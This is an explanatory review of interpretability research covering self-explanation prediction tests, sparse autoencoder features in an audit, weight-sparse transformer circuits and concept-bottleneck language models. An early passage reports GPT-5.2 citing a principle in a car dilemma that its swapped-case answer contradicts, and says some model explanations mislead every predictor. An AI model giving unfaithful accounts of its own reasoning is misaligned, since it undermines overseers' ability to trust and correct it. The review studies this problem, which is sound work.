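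Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions. Most of the questions came from real datasets on subjects such as diabetes, income and staff turnover. The two cases in a pair differed in at most two features. Five language models, including some of the 18, made the predictions. The explanations of all 18 models helped, with scores between 11.0% and 36.5%. They helped most with diabetes (42.8% on average) and least with moral dilemmas (6.0%).

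In one of these dilemmas, a car will kill four men if it continues and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Anyone who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would continue again. Across the models, 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

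The researchers also replaced each explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer:

| Model family | Score with the model's own explanation | Score with another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every model family, a model's own explanation improved predictions more than another model's did, and the differences were larger than chance would explain. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. But another model's explanation provided between 88% and 95% of the benefit, so most of the improvement came from a sensible account of why any model might give that answer, which doesn't require access to the model that gave it. A score of 35% is good evidence that an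 explanation is useful for prediction, but much weaker evidence that it is faithful.

### Do people predict better too?

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) gave a similar test to 28 volunteers. Each volunteer saw a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up. They then saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer and predicted again.

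Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Extra time to think may account for part of the small gain in accuracy. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and people might learn more from a newer model's explanations.

The volunteers' comments suggest that an explanation helps when it states a rule that also applies to the follow-up question. Volunteers did well with such explanations and badly with ones that gave a convincing detail that had no bearing on GPT-4's next answer. In one case where a correct first prediction became a wrong one, the explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and the volunteer concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

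Hong and Roth also used language models as readers, which benefited far more than people did. The weaker of two models gained about 30 percentage points and the stronger about 15. A language model's predictions matched people's on only about 60% of the questions that people answered, compared with 50% by chance. These differences are a reason not to assume that people would benefit as much as the five predictors in Mayne and colleagues' study did.

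### Features from inside the model

Researchers can avoid relying on what a model writes by examining its *activations*, the numbers that its layers compute while processing a text. Single activations are hard to interpret, because the same neuron may respond to several unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that learns to break them down into simpler parts. If h is the list of activations for one token, the autoencoder approximates it as

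h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Each d is a fixed pattern, called a feature, and each a is the strength of that feature for this token. There may be many thousands of features, but training keeps almost all the strengths at zero, so only a few features describe any one token. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts in which it is strongest. If these are mostly insults, they might call it "insults".

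This is a post-hoc explanation, and it can be unfaithful because the sum only approximates the activations and the label may be wrong. In the terms of Rizzo et al., the strengths are evidence and the label is an interpretation. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, also warn that such explanations may partly reflect the abstractions researchers have chosen. Still, 31% of the 617 papers reviewed by Moshkovitz and colleagues dealt with concept-based explanations, a category that includes sparse autoencoders.

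Guo and colleagues tested whether such features help with an audit. They trained two transformers, the type of network behind current language models, one on data with toxic comments and one on data without them. A judge saw a text and the features that mattered most when a model processed it, then had to decide whether that model had been trained on toxic comments. The table shows how much the features improved the judge's accuracy, where 0.01 is one percentage point.

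| Features shown | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.04 |

Guo and colleagues also used their decision framework to calculate how well an ideal reasoner could do. The useful information increased up to three features and then levelled off, because three features contained almost all the information relevant to the task. The judge therefore failed to use most of the information in three features. Its accuracy kept rising with the fourth and fifth features, although these added almost no information, perhaps because they repeated the earlier information in a form that was easier to use.

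Another language model, Qwen3-14B, stood in for human judges. Human auditors might make better use of the features, or might misread their labels, and this experiment can't show which. A comparison with randomly chosen features would also be useful, because random highlighting had helped people judge hotel reviews.

### Language models with few connections

Moshkovitz and colleagues write that no known design makes large language models interpretable. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI have begun work on one, using small models that write Python code. Their *weight-sparse* transformers have very few connections. After every training step, the software sets all but the largest weights to zero, and it keeps fewer weights as training proceeds. The sparsest models keep about one weight in a thousand.

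The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks and looked for the *circuit* behind each one, meaning the smallest part of the model that can do the task. To find it, they froze as many other parts as possible at their average activation. The circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary, or dense, model that predicted text equally well. When the researchers disabled only the circuit, the model did badly at the task, which is evidence that the model uses the circuit.

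One task is to close quoted text with the right mark, single or double. The circuit has nine connections. One neuron detects that a token is an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. The attention mechanism then uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where its sign determines which closing mark the model predicts.

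Another circuit determines whether a list is nested inside another list and so needs two closing brackets. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens and treats the list as nested if the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues realised that a long list would dilute this average. In simplified numbers, two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 give only 0.05, the same as one among 20. They correctly predicted that the model would treat long nested lists as simple ones.

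This is a successful counterfactual simulation, and it is more demanding than most because the researchers discovered a failure they hadn't known about. But they had built the model themselves and spent about a day on each of three circuits, chosen because they looked simple, so their results don't show that other readers could do the same. They measure interpretability mainly by counting the connections in a circuit, but this sparsity count only indirectly indicates how easy the circuit is to understand.

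A weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as a dense model of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They have therefore begun training sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with a translation between the two sets of activations. In one early experiment, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which then became much more likely to predict the other type of mark.

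### How many of the weights can people describe?

A circuit explains only one task, and its parts may also do other things. The four main components of the circuit for quotation marks have 41 connections to the rest of the model, but this task uses only nine of them. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) therefore asked whether one short description can cover everything a weight does.

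Researchers set a single weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then proposed descriptions of those places, such as "after a verb of speaking". To test a description, the researchers restored the weight only where the description applied, and then only where it didn't. Suppose removing the weight increases the model's error by 0.010. If restoring it in the described places leaves an increase of only 0.001, the description accounts for 90% of the effect. Restoring it everywhere else should make little difference. They required a score of at least 75% on both tests, checked the descriptions on new text, and rejected any that applied to more than half of all positions.

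| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable description |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's weight-sparse model | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between the two models trained on stories, which have the same architecture. The sparse one did about six times better. OpenAI's model and Pythia-70m differ in training text as well as sparsity, and Python code may be easier to describe. Even in OpenAI's model, 85% of the nonzero weights had no reliable short description. The descriptions cover only when a weight matters, not what it contributes. Software scored the descriptions, so the study provides evidence that they are faithful but doesn't test whether people understand them.

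### Language models that use named concepts

Other developers have added concept bottlenecks to language models, so that a prediction has to pass through properties with names that people understand. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) did this for classifying and generating text. They report that their classifiers were about as accurate as black boxes, and sometimes more so. When the model generates text, users can detect harmful concepts and steer the model away from them.

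The company Guide Labs has applied the idea to a much larger model. Its *Steerling-8B* (2026) presents a language model with 8 billion parameters that can trace each token it generates to the user's input, to named concepts and to its training data. The company's *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* describes the concept module that every prediction must pass through. Guide Labs trained the model on 1.35 trillion tokens and claims that it performs in the same range as models trained on two to seven times as much data. If this is right, the loss of capability is far smaller than for weight-sparse models.

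In June 2026, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* went further, claiming that capability and interpretability improve together as such models grow. These are the developer's own results, and the claim about interpretability rests partly on how well the model separates its concepts internally, which doesn't show that readers can use them. The concepts may also carry hidden information, as they do in smaller concept bottleneck models. Researchers could test whether this misleads readers by showing them the concepts behind one answer and asking them to predict the model's answer to a related question.
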